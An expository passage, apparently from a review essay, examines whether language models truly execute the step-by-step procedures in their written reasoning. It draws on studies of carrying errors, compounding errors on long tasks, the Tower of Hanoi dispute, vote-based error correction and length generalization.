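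The objection is that finer steps only move the gap between explanation and execution to a smaller operation. In Zhou and colleagues' prompt, the model works out the carry by writing (15−5)/10 = 1. This describes a subtraction and a division, but the network may just associate a total of 15 with a carry of 1. Even if the prompt put the subtraction and division on separate lines, the model would still produce each line through a computation it doesn't write down. If asked how it subtracted 5 from 15, the model could give an explanation as wrong as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of 36+59.

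That is true of any trace, but it matters only when the description explains how the smaller operation works. Unlike an instruction to add two digits, "carry 1 because the total is at least 10" gives a method, and the model may not compute the carry that way. The swaps in *Modular Arithmetic* give reason to doubt that it does, since they suggest that models compute the digit and the carry separately, at least when they answer directly.

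The comparison with chips also has a weakness. People can ignore how a chip adds because engineers design it to give the right result for every pair of numbers it accepts, but a trained network has no such guarantee. If the network's method is only approximate, it will agree with the written rule on most inputs and differ on a few.

### Where the approximation fails

A model's wrong answers can be misleading about their cause. When GPT-J answered a sum with a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these mistakes were no more likely when the units added up to 10 or more. Forgotten carries, which also make an answer 10 too low, would have produced mistakes mainly in those sums. They think the last layers cause the mistakes by favoring numbers that are 10 apart, because of the period-10 circle. If so, more practice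 with the carrying rule might not correct them.

Satariyan and colleagues' network made a different kind of mistake. Its wrong digits were almost always off by one, as a slightly wrong position on a ring would produce. Most were in the middle of the answer, where each digit depends on the most products, even though the rule for multiplication treats every column alike. When the researchers let a network write out its steps, it reached 100% accuracy.

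*Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites earlier work that links accuracy to the same kind of imprecision. In that work, researchers could predict a model's arithmetic accuracy from how closely its representation of the answer followed a perfect wave.

Some digit patterns are also harder than others under the same rule. In Dalton's tests, which combined direct answers with written reasoning, the three versions of Olmo-3-7B got 96.8–100% of sums right when a carry ran through every column. They got only 65.6–73.8% right when the digits looked likely to cause carries but formed no long chain. Testing only long carries would suggest that the model had mastered the rule. Familiarity may explain some of its success on those sums, since Dalton found 9999+1=10000 in the model's public training data.

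An approximate step can also get one part right and another wrong. Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12 but did worse as the sums grew, although the rule of starting again after December works for any number. Feucht and colleagues took questions the model got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, and copied the relevant activations into an ordinary addition prompt. In 63% of these tests, the model wrote the correct sum (30 for the October question), so in those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

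Smaller steps reduce this risk because they leave fewer cases to get wrong. Adding two digits and a carry has only 10×10×2 = 200 possible inputs, while adding two digits of each number at once has 20,000. Llama-3.1-8B gets 98% of two-digit sums right, but that still leaves about 200 of the 10,000 wrong. A developer can check all 200 inputs of the smaller step, as Mohsenvand did with the worksheet views, and then the hidden method no longer matters for those inputs. But in an ordinary scratchpad, the model also has to find the right digits in a growing text, so a perfect score on 200 isolated sums doesn't guarantee that it will get them right in a long trace.

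## What do failures on long procedures show?

A model can get each step of a procedure right in isolation and still fail when it has to do hundreds of them in a row. It may have been running the procedure and made an occasional mistake. Or it may have stopped running the procedure at some point, or never started, and written lines that only look like steps. The final answer is wrong in both cases, so the pattern of the failures matters more than their number for telling the two apart.

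If a model is running the procedure, its slips should fall on different steps each time it tries the same task, and after a slip it should keep applying the step rule to the wrong state. A model that has stopped running the procedure is more likely to skip steps, get stuck in a loop, or fail sooner just because the task is bigger.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that an error on one step doesn't change the odds on any other, and that the model never corrects itself. The probability that it gets all n steps right is then

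p × p × … × p = p<sup>n</sup>

A model that is right on 99% of steps will finish 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing about 693. Accuracy should therefore fall steeply on longer tasks even if the model runs the procedure faithfully at every step. Departures from this predicted decline are more informative than the decline itself.

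### Up to 95 steps of arithmetic

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested 15 open models, with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, on 55,000 examples. Each example has two numbers, x and y, and a list of simple operations. With x=6 and y=2, one of their short procedures goes like this:

| Instruction | Value |
|---|---|
| S<sub>1</sub> = x, S<sub>2</sub> = y | 6 and 2 |
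| S<sub>3</sub> = S<sub>1</sub> + S<sub>2</sub> | 8 |
| S<sub>4</sub> = S<sub>3</sub> − S<sub>2</sub> | 6 |
| S<sub>5</sub> = S<sub>4</sub> / S<sub>2</sub> | 3 |
| S<sub>6</sub> = S<sub>5</sub> × S<sub>3</sub> | 24 |
| S<sub>7</sub> = S<sub>6</sub> − S<sub>4</sub> | 18 |

The prompt gives every step, so the model has nothing to plan. Average accuracy still fell from 63% on procedures with 5 steps to 20% on those with 95. The formula can match either figure, but not both:

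| Assumption | Accuracy at 5 steps | Accuracy at 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every model has p = 0.912 | 63% | 0.02% |
| Every model has p = 0.983 | 92% | 20% |
| Ten models have p = 0.988 and five always fail | 63% | 21% |
| Observed average | 63% | 20% |

One constant error rate therefore doesn't fit. The third row shows that this mismatch can arise even when models behave no differently on long procedures. In that invented example, every model's error rate stays constant. The five very weak models pull down the average at 5 steps, but their scores have little or no room to fall by 95. Panda and colleagues' sample included two models, Mistral-7B and Olmo-3-7B, that scored very low at every length, while six others dropped by more than 55 percentage points.

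The steps also differ in difficulty. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, and some of the repeated multiplications produced numbers with more than 190 digits. Some errors don't affect the score, because answers were compared to only three decimal places and a long product of numbers between 0 and 1 soon rounds to 0.000.

The average curve therefore can't show whether the models were running the procedure. In the study's easiest setting, each step used the most recent values. When steps could refer to values up to seven steps back, average accuracy dropped by a further 24 points. The kinds of operations were the same, so much of the added difficulty probably came from finding the right value in the text.

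As the procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of outputs with a readable final answer also fell by about 25 points. Since accuracy fell by 43 points, missing answers could account for at most a little over half of the decline. Many models wrote fewer steps than the procedure contained. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the share of outputs with exactly the right number of steps fell by 54 points. OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model showed little change on this measure, but it often gave its answer near the start without writing out the steps.

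Missing steps in an output are evidence against the idea that the model runs the whole procedure and makes occasional mistakes. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers counted steps by searching for labels such as "Step 12", and a model might combine two steps under one label. An early answer is weaker evidence still, since some models wrote every step, answered, and then kept writing at great length. After giving a wrong answer, a model almost never gave the right one later in the same output.

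### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple started an argument about whether models can follow an algorithm they are given. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi drew the most attention. In this puzzle, a stack of disks stands on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup>−1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

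Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved puzzles with five disks almost every time. Models began to fail at around eight disks, and with a few more their success rate dropped to nearly zero. Shojaee and colleagues then put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks. They got the same result on Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of colored pieces have to change places. This surprised them, because finding a solution should take much more computation than following one.

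A simpler explanation for the Tower of Hanoi result is that the models already knew the algorithm, so the prompt added no information, and they failed in carrying it out. Sinha and colleagues argue along these lines, noting that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before they went wrong.

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came within days, and Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection concerned the length of the output, since in someone else's repeat of the test a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also objected to scoring that treats one wrong move as total failure. By the p<sup>n</sup> formula, a model that gets 99.99% of tokens right has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. Some of the River Crossing puzzles, where pairs of people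 share a boat, also had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot all cross under the rules in a boat that holds three.

The objection to the River Crossing puzzles is correct, and it invalidates the results for the larger ones. The output limit is a poor explanation for the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. At Lawsen's corrected estimate of 10 tokens per move, solutions for up to about 12 disks fit within the 64,000 tokens that Shojaee and colleagues allowed, yet most models collapsed before nine. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early.

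Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always wrote a correct one. This is good evidence that they had learned the algorithm, but a computer running the program would make the 32,767 moves. The result is another case of the explain–execute gap.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) then tested the objections. To avoid the output limit, it asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. The model still struggled at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, it succeeded even with 100 pairs and a boat for four, so a long solution is evidently not enough to make a model fail. It had most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three,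 where few sequences of moves work.

Another objection was that the models had no tools and had to keep track of the disks themselves. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a program that moved the disks, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each move. With this program, the models failed with fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They kept returning to positions they had already visited, often repeating the same moves from there.

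The shortest solution never visits a position twice, so occasional slips in following it don't explain why a model goes in circles. But the program required the model to choose each move, so the test measured planning as well as execution. Su and colleagues also ran each test only once, on models that are well out of date.

The central claim, that supplying the algorithm doesn't help, is itself in dispute. *Improving Reachability on Reasoning Puzzles* reports that giving models suitable algorithms substantially improved their accuracy and let them solve larger puzzles before they collapsed. The choice of algorithm may explain the disagreement, because some are easier to run than others. The textbook solution to the Tower of Hanoi is recursive. To move ten disks, it first moves nine to the spare peg, then the largest disk, then the nine again, and it treats the nine in the same way. Whoever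 runs it must remember their place in many unfinished tasks. An equivalent rule for an even number of disks needs much less:

1. If the last move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
2. If it did, make the only legal move that uses another disk.

Here the state is just the position of the disks and the last move.

Occasional slips can't easily explain one result in Shojaee and colleagues' own data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves on the 10-disk puzzle, but failed before move 50 on the 12-disk one. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the puzzle for 10. If the model had been following that solution with a constant error rate, it should have got about equally far in both. It may have approached the larger puzzle differently from the start. Shojaee and colleagues also found that reasoning got shorter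 once puzzles grew past a certain size, even though the models had plenty of tokens left.

*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example of what can happen after the first error. Qwen3-4B, a small model, was solving the puzzle with seven disks, which takes 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were correct, but at move 23 it put disk 5 on disk 3, which is illegal. In the shortest solution, every odd-numbered move is of the smallest disk, so this also broke the pattern the model had been following. It then wrote about 40 more invalid moves and, at move 63, wrote that all the disks had arrived. The first error might have been a slip, but after it the model was no longer running the algorithm.

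### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues separated execution from planning with a much simpler task. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested got the first turn right almost every time. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. By the formula, a 50% chance requires only about 95% accuracy per turn, so accuracy must have dropped after the first turn.

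To confirm this, the researchers measured whether each update was correct given the previous total, even if that total was wrong. If a model should have written 40 but wrote 50, and then added 7 to get 57, the second update counts as correct. Accuracy on this measure fell as the turns went on. The cause might be the longer text, or the model's earlier mistakes might make new ones more likely.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by replacing the model's previous answers with a history that was either fully correct or contained a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a correct history, some models were less accurate at that point than on the first turn, so length does some harm. But all the models did worse as the share of errors in the history increased. Length harmed larger models less. DeepSeek-V3 and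 Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

A step rule uses only the latest state and the next input, so earlier mistakes should make no difference once the model has that state. They made almost none in the small networks that Zhang and colleagues trained to track states. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model also continues its text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain another. If so, the model partly runs the procedure and partly imitates what it has already written, and its errors are not independent, as p<sup>n</sup> requires them to be.

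The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models didn't refer back to their previous answers. A model that doesn't use the old total has to add up all the earlier numbers again. That would protect it from old errors, but claim (3) would then fail, because the new state would not come from the last one written. For models that don't reason first, removing earlier turns from the conversation helped, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

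The researchers also gave the models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 got about 99.99% of its steps right. Large models that answered directly couldn't get beyond six words. These figures are from September 2025, and they overstate how well models run a procedure in sequence, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups.

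*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar decline when the prompt defines a simple machine with a fixed set of states and the model has to follow it through a series of inputs. The models followed the rules for a few turns and then lost track as the series got longer.

### A million steps without an error

If the trouble comes from long texts and old mistakes, one remedy is to show the model neither. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that was far from the best available at the time. Each move is a separate call to the model, with a prompt that contains the rules, the two-part strategy above, the last move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the new position,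 which then go into the next prompt.

Splitting the task in this way keeps p from falling as the run goes on, because every prompt is short and contains none of the earlier reasoning. The chance of getting through n steps without an error is still p<sup>n</sup>, which is practically zero for a million steps at 99.9% accuracy per step. But splitting also makes it possible to correct errors by voting.

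For each move, Meyerson and colleagues collected several answers and accepted one as soon as it was k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with one another. The probability that the right answer wins is then

p<sup>k</sup> / (p<sup>k</sup> + (1−p)<sup>k</sup>)

and the probability of completing all the steps is this value raised to the power of the number of steps. For the puzzle with 20 disks, the formula gives:

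| Accuracy of a single answer | No voting | Lead of 3 votes | Lead of 4 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | practically 0 | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | practically 0 | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per move. Voting works on single moves because the right move is by far the most common answer. It would be useless on whole solutions because, at 99% accuracy per step, hardly any attempt at a million moves would be correct, and any two attempts would probably differ.

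Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the run finished without error. They also discarded any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since such replies were more often wrong. Discarding them mattered because the formula assumes that the model's errors on a step are independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. In the full run, however, one move needed 18 votes. The smallest available disk other than disk 1 was on top of the third peg, but in its wrong answers the model treated that peg's bottom disk as the top one.

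For most moves, these results fit the idea of occasional slips very well. Given the same state, the same model usually applied the rule correctly, and when it didn't, another try corrected the mistake. The results are weaker evidence about whether a model can run the whole algorithm, because an ordinary program stored the position, wrote each prompt, rejected bad replies, counted the votes and moved on to the next step. The researchers supplied the strategy, and the model applied the step rule a few million times.

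Ordinary software calls the network again for each token in any language model, but in a normal scratchpad the model itself has to find the latest state among everything it has written, keep its place and decide when to stop. In Meyerson and colleagues' system, the program does all of that. As with Mohsenvand's worksheet, this more or less guarantees claim (3), because the prompt contains no other source for the new state.

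Developers have since used the same division of labor for practical tasks. *SKILL.state* (2026) describes a system in which software keeps a checked record of the current state and throws away the model's reasoning after each step. The system used far fewer tokens than systems that keep the whole conversation, and it performed about as well.

### Steps that fail every time

Voting can't correct an error that the model makes on most of its tries. If the model has a 40% chance of getting a step right, requiring a three-vote lead lowers that to 23%, and requiring a larger lead lowers it further. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports such steps in Checker Jumping. It supplied the strategy and tested OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both set to reason only briefly, along with two open models.

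On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was no more than 8% on any move. On Checker Jumping, it was close to perfect on nearly all steps but got a few wrong more than half the time. With voting and a separate call for each move, it solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each color, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

The models usually chose the right move on these steps but then wrote out the new board incorrectly. When a red checker joined a long row of red checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out, which made the board too short. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker. Different models failed on largely different steps, so the difficulty comes more from the models than from the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that it might help to number each checker, as the disks are in the Tower of Hanoi, but they haven't tested this.

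The model follows the procedure with its own version of the step rule, which agrees with the stated rule on most boards and differs on a few, much as approximate addition gives the right sum for most pairs of numbers. The failures recur in the same places, so they aren't random slips, and the model handles the steps before and after them correctly, so it hasn't abandoned the procedure.

Accuracy also depends on where the model starts. With 15 checkers of each color, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started there, and every time when it started two steps earlier. A program that applied the rule would do equally well from either point. Having a few correct steps already in the text improved the model's accuracy, whereas Sinha and colleagues saw errors in the text lower it.

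Pushkin and Abbé used this to repair the weak steps. When the model's answers for a move disagree, their method has the model write eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then takes a vote among the results. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each color, which take 195 moves. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 of each color, which take 323 moves.

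### Where the limit stands

The models that collapsed at eight disks were from early 2025, and the newest ones can carry out much longer calculations. The best models in Mohsenvand's October 2026 test made only a few errors on sums of up to 1,000 digits, and schoolbook addition of two 1,000-digit numbers takes about 1,000 steps. But the models in that test could choose their own method, so the result doesn't show how far they can follow a prescribed one.

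Models still do worse on harder tasks when the procedures are longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event has to cause the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 steps was about a fifth of its score with a few. Its scores fell much less when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding software. The model has to plan each stage as well as carry it out, so the decline may come from planning as much as from execution.

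Models also struggle to find the step where a long run went wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), GPT-5.5 read records of long software tasks that had failed because of an error at a single step. It identified the exact step in 21.9% of cases and came within three steps of it in 48.7%. A model that can't find its first error is unlikely to return to the last correct state and continue from there.

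## What does success on longer inputs show?

The step rule for addition is the same for the twelfth digit as for the second, so a model that has learned it from short sums should manage longer ones. Researchers therefore often use length generalization to judge whether a model has learned an algorithm. Zhou and colleagues call such generalization a good indication that the model has done so, and *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) treats failure on longer inputs as a sign that it hasn't.

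A model that succeeds on longer inputs may be using another method that gives the same answers as the rule at the lengths tested. Failure is also inconclusive, because a model can have the rule and still lose its place in a longer text.

### From parity to a conjecture

Anil, Wu and colleagues ran some of the first systematic tests in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022). They trained LaMDA, Google's language model, at sizes from 244 million to 64 billion parameters to directly output the parity of lists of up to about 20 bits. The models were almost perfect at those lengths but got rapidly worse on longer lists, and the largest did little better than the smallest.

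A second experiment, which kept every list at 30 bits and varied only the number of 1s, suggests why. Models trained on lists with 10 to 20 ones got every list in that range right, but outside it they did no better on average than guessing. They had apparently learned to count the 1s and link each total to an answer. Knowing that 15 is odd doesn't help with a total of 23, so this method can't extend to longer lists. In this case, the failure did point to the lack of a rule that the models could apply at each step.

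A year later, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, tried to predict which tasks extend to new lengths. (The first author had also led the work on algorithmic prompting.) They studied *transformers*, the type of network with attention and MLP layers that underlies almost all current language models. A trained transformer can process inputs of different lengths with the same weights, so in principle it can contain one program that works for all of them. Their simplest example is counting from one number to another. To write the next token, a network could do the following:

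1. Find the first and last numbers of the count in the prompt.
2. If it has written nothing yet, write the first number. If it has just written the last one, stop.
3. Otherwise, add 1 to the number it has just written.

None of these instructions depends on how far the network has to count. Networks trained on counts of up to 60 numbers were almost perfect on counts of 150, the longest tested.

To identify tasks with such programs, the researchers used RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can easily do. It has no loops, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare two positions in the text or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. They conjecture that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L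 program solves the task at every length and the training examples are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on them.

Counting, sorting, finding the most common item and copying a list with no repeated items all have short RASP-L programs, and trained networks could do all four on longer inputs than they were trained on. The researchers found no such programs for addition, parity or copying lists with repeated items. Networks trained on addition or parity did no better than guessing on inputs only five tokens longer than those in training.

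A scratchpad can make a hard task easy by this standard, because each forward pass has to carry out only one round of the loop. For parity, the researchers put a label before every bit and had the network write the label of each 1, followed by the running parity. After training on lists of up to 40 bits, every network was perfect on lists of 50. But for finding the most common item, a scratchpad in a format that looks natural to people gave worse results than no scratchpad.

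The conjecture is about which tasks generalize, and the researchers don't claim that a trained network contains the RASP-L program. The conjecture is also hard to test strictly, because there may always be a shorter program that nobody has found. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) casts doubt on the idea that a short program makes a task easy to learn for large networks, which probably start out mixing many computations.

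### Losing the place in a longer text

Most models use a *position encoding*, a signal that marks each token's place in the text. If each position has its own learned signal and no training input is longer than 40 tokens, the signals from position 41 onward get no training. A model that has learned the correct rule for each step could then still attend to the wrong tokens. Developers can reduce this problem by starting each training example at a random position, as Zhou, Bradley and colleagues did.

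Finding the right digit can be difficult even when the position signals work. Transformers often copy text by looking for an earlier occurrence of the current token and writing whatever came after it. This works for the list 4, 7, 2, 9 because each digit occurs once. Repeated digits, which are more common in longer numbers, make the method ambiguous. In 4, 7, 4, 9, for example, one 4 is followed by 7 and the other by 9, so the network needs another way to choose between them.

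Zhou, Bradley and colleagues got networks to add longer numbers by giving matching digits of the two numbers the same label and having the network write the answer from right to left. For example, 54+37 became a5 b4 + a3 b7, with the answer b1 a9. Once the training sums had more than 40 digits, most networks could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every column. Neither change altered the rule for adding a column, so the failures with unlabeled digits were poor evidence that transformers can't learn to carry.

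Anil and colleagues found a similar problem in scratchpads. They trained LaMDA to write the running parity after each bit, but it still failed on longer lists, making errors even in early steps that it got right when the list was short. They concluded that its attention wasn't picking out the relevant bit. Padding the examples to keep each bit at the same distance from its step helped but didn't solve the problem.

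A LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters did much better with a few worked examples in its prompt and no further training. The examples followed a coin through a handful of flips, and the model could then follow up to 20 flips with fair accuracy. The solution repeated each flip's number and the person's name, which may have helped the model find the right flip.

Zhou and colleagues' analysis of Codex's mistakes in addition gives the clearest evidence that a model can have a sound rule and still fail. Most runs that went wrong did so in the early steps, when many digits remained. If Codex had had trouble repeating the rule more times than in the prompt's short sums, its errors should have appeared late in the run. Codex got only about 4% of the sums wrong, so there were plenty of late steps where a first error could have appeared.

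The researchers also checked each kind of operation in Codex's traces:

| Operation | Correct in all test sums | Correct in sums with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the second number's remaining digits | 97.9% | 46.2% |
| Count the second number's digits | 99.0% | 75.6% |
| Copy the answer so far | 99.1% | 78.2% |
| Work out the new carry | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| Add the two digits and the carry | 100% | 100% |

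Codex never made a mistake in adding the digits. It had the most trouble copying the remaining digits from one step to the next, and the early steps of a long sum have the longest lists to copy. By the last few steps, these lists were as short as those in the prompt. Codex's errors evidently came more from the size of the state than from the number of steps.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, identify two operations that limit how far written traces can extend: copying arbitrary text, and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times, for example when a trace contains B=5, then B=7, then B=5 again. For copying, they give each position a unique marker, or *signpost*. For changing values, they record the old value along with the new one, so the network can work out the current value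 by counting the changes in each direction, without finding the last one.

The researchers trained networks of 25 million parameters on inputs up to length 30 and tested them up to length 60. Within each task, only the format of the trace differed. Parity traces that recorded only changes worked at twice the training length, while ordinary traces failed. In a task about the order of five objects after a series of rearrangements, signposts worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and also recording the changes improved the results further. These figures come from the best three training runs for each format, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer inputs, so they show what a format makes possible, and a typical run may do worse.

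Numbered markers in the prompt also generally helped three already trained models, including Llama-3.3-70B, and tended to help more on longer inputs. The models' weights didn't change, so the markers must have helped them use abilities they already had.

A longer text can also weaken attention. An attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens in proportion to e<sup>score</sup>, where the score measures how well a token matches what the head is looking for. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, calculate what this requires. If the right token has score a<sub>1</sub> and n competing tokens each have score a<sub>2</sub>, the right token gets more attention than all the others together only if

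a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>2</sub> > ln(n)

A lead of 3 is enough against 20 competitors but not against 21. A head trained only on short inputs may never have needed a bigger lead.

Models can avoid much of this by working in short segments. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports Sudoku experiments in which the total length of the reasoning varied by orders of magnitude between training and test, while segment length stayed about the same. According to the paper, this is much easier than ordinary length generalization. The experiments also fit the results of Mohsenvand and of Meyerson and colleagues, whose models could continue almost indefinitely when software gave them only the current state.

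### Two ways to sort

Sorting has a one-line RASP-L program, so the conjecture predicts that networks trained to sort will also sort longer lists than they saw in training. Gatmiry and colleagues found that only some networks do, even when all of them sort perfectly at the training length.

Their networks had two layers, each with one attention head, and no position encoding. Each network received 16 different whole numbers in random order and had to write them from smallest to largest. The numbers came from a fixed range, such as 1 to 256, and training used new lists throughout. Every network reached 100% accuracy on lists of 16. In the main comparison, the networks differed only in their random starting weights.

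The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each trained network. Some networks still sorted every list correctly, while the accuracy of the others fell to about zero. Gatmiry and colleagues call the first group *single-stage* and the second *two-stage*. On lists longer than 16, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect and the single-stage networks failed.

The difference comes largely from the gaps between the numbers. After writing 40, a network has to find the next larger number in the list. With 16 numbers between 1 and 256, that number is about 15 higher on average. With 128 numbers it is about 2 higher, and with all 256 it is exactly 1 higher. Single-stage networks can't sort a run of consecutive numbers, such as 40 to 55, even when the list is short. Random lists of 16 numbers are almost never that closely spaced, so this weakness didn't lower the networks' measured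 accuracy at the training length. It does lower it on longer lists, where the numbers are closer together.

In a single-stage network, attention spreads over several numbers just above the current one, and later parts of the network seem to select among them. In a two-stage network, the first attention layer mainly handles small gaps and the second handles larger ones. The first layer also seems to set an upper limit for the second layer's search. When the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a particular number, the second usually attended to one between that number and the current one.

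This division of work leaves fewer candidates to choose from. On lists eight times as long as those in training, the first layer attended noticeably to about three numbers in two-stage networks and about nine in single-stage ones. The researchers think this probably explains the results, but parts of the explanation are still hypotheses.

Small changes to the starting weights could determine which solution a network learned. In one experiment with 100 sets of starting weights, 26% of the networks became two-stage when both layers started at the same scale. All of them did when the second layer's starting weights were 30% larger, and none did when the first layer's were 20% larger instead.

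Using both layers isn't always better. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained networks to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed, and the single-stage networks generalized better. The two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the smallest, which happens more often in longer lists. They did better than single-stage networks on some lists with repeated numbers, but not enough to make up the difference. On a third task, making change by always taking the largest coin that fits, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to generalize better, but the pattern was less clear than for sorting.

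Accuracy on longer inputs therefore depends partly on which of the cases a network handles badly become common at those lengths. Accuracy also doesn't show which internal method a network uses. The two-stage sorting networks generalized almost perfectly, but they didn't all divide the work in the same way. Without the second attention layer, most, but not all, still found the next number when the gap was 1.

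These networks write only the sorted list and have no scratchpad, so the study can't show whether a model uses its written steps. It is relevant to scratchpads because of claim (4), which is about the computation inside a single step. Two models could write identical traces for every problem of the training length but compute the lines differently. Longer problems would reveal this only if they included steps where the two methods give different results.

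Sorting is especially likely to contain such steps, because finding the next number becomes harder as the list fills up. In long addition, every step adds two digits and a carry, so longer sums make the digits harder to find but don't introduce new kinds of addition. This makes it easier for a model to succeed on longer sums, but its success is little evidence of how it adds two digits.

### Help from a longer task

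A network can also learn to handle longer inputs on one task by training on longer inputs in another. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse order. Networks trained only on this task struggled with longer numbers. Other networks also trained on two parts of addition, adding each column without carrying and marking the columns that produce a carry, with numbers of up to 32 digits. These networks could often add numbers well over 16 digits long, in many cases up to the lengths they could handle in the two additional tasks.

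Training on long subtractions also helped. Long inputs alone did not, since training networks to copy the first of two long numbers had no benefit. The results varied considerably between networks that differed only in their starting weights.

Cai and colleagues found early evidence that the benefit goes along with using the same attention heads for both tasks. Addition and subtraction line up the same digits but use different rules within each column, so the longer task may mainly teach the network to locate the right digits. However, the experiments don't rule out that the two parts of addition also taught it more about the rule itself.

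The result makes length tests on large language models harder to interpret. Codex's prompt contained only short sums, but its original training text probably contained longer ones, along with many other tasks that involve working through a list. Cai and colleagues found signs of such an effect in SmolLM-360M, a small pretrained model. They took copies from different points in its original training and trained each on addition and maze problems. Copies that had already been trained on more ordinary text and code did better on longer problems.

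### Larger puzzles

Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, tested length generalization on four puzzles that come in sizes 1 to 10. They trained small models on sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. The model receives the current position and the goal, writes the next position, and then receives its own output as the new current position. No long record of earlier moves builds up, so a growing text can't explain the failures. These are the best results for each puzzle:

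| Puzzle | New puzzles of sizes 1–7 | Sizes 8–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Block World | 97.3% | 81.0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Checker Jumping | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| River Crossing | 0.0% | 0.0% |

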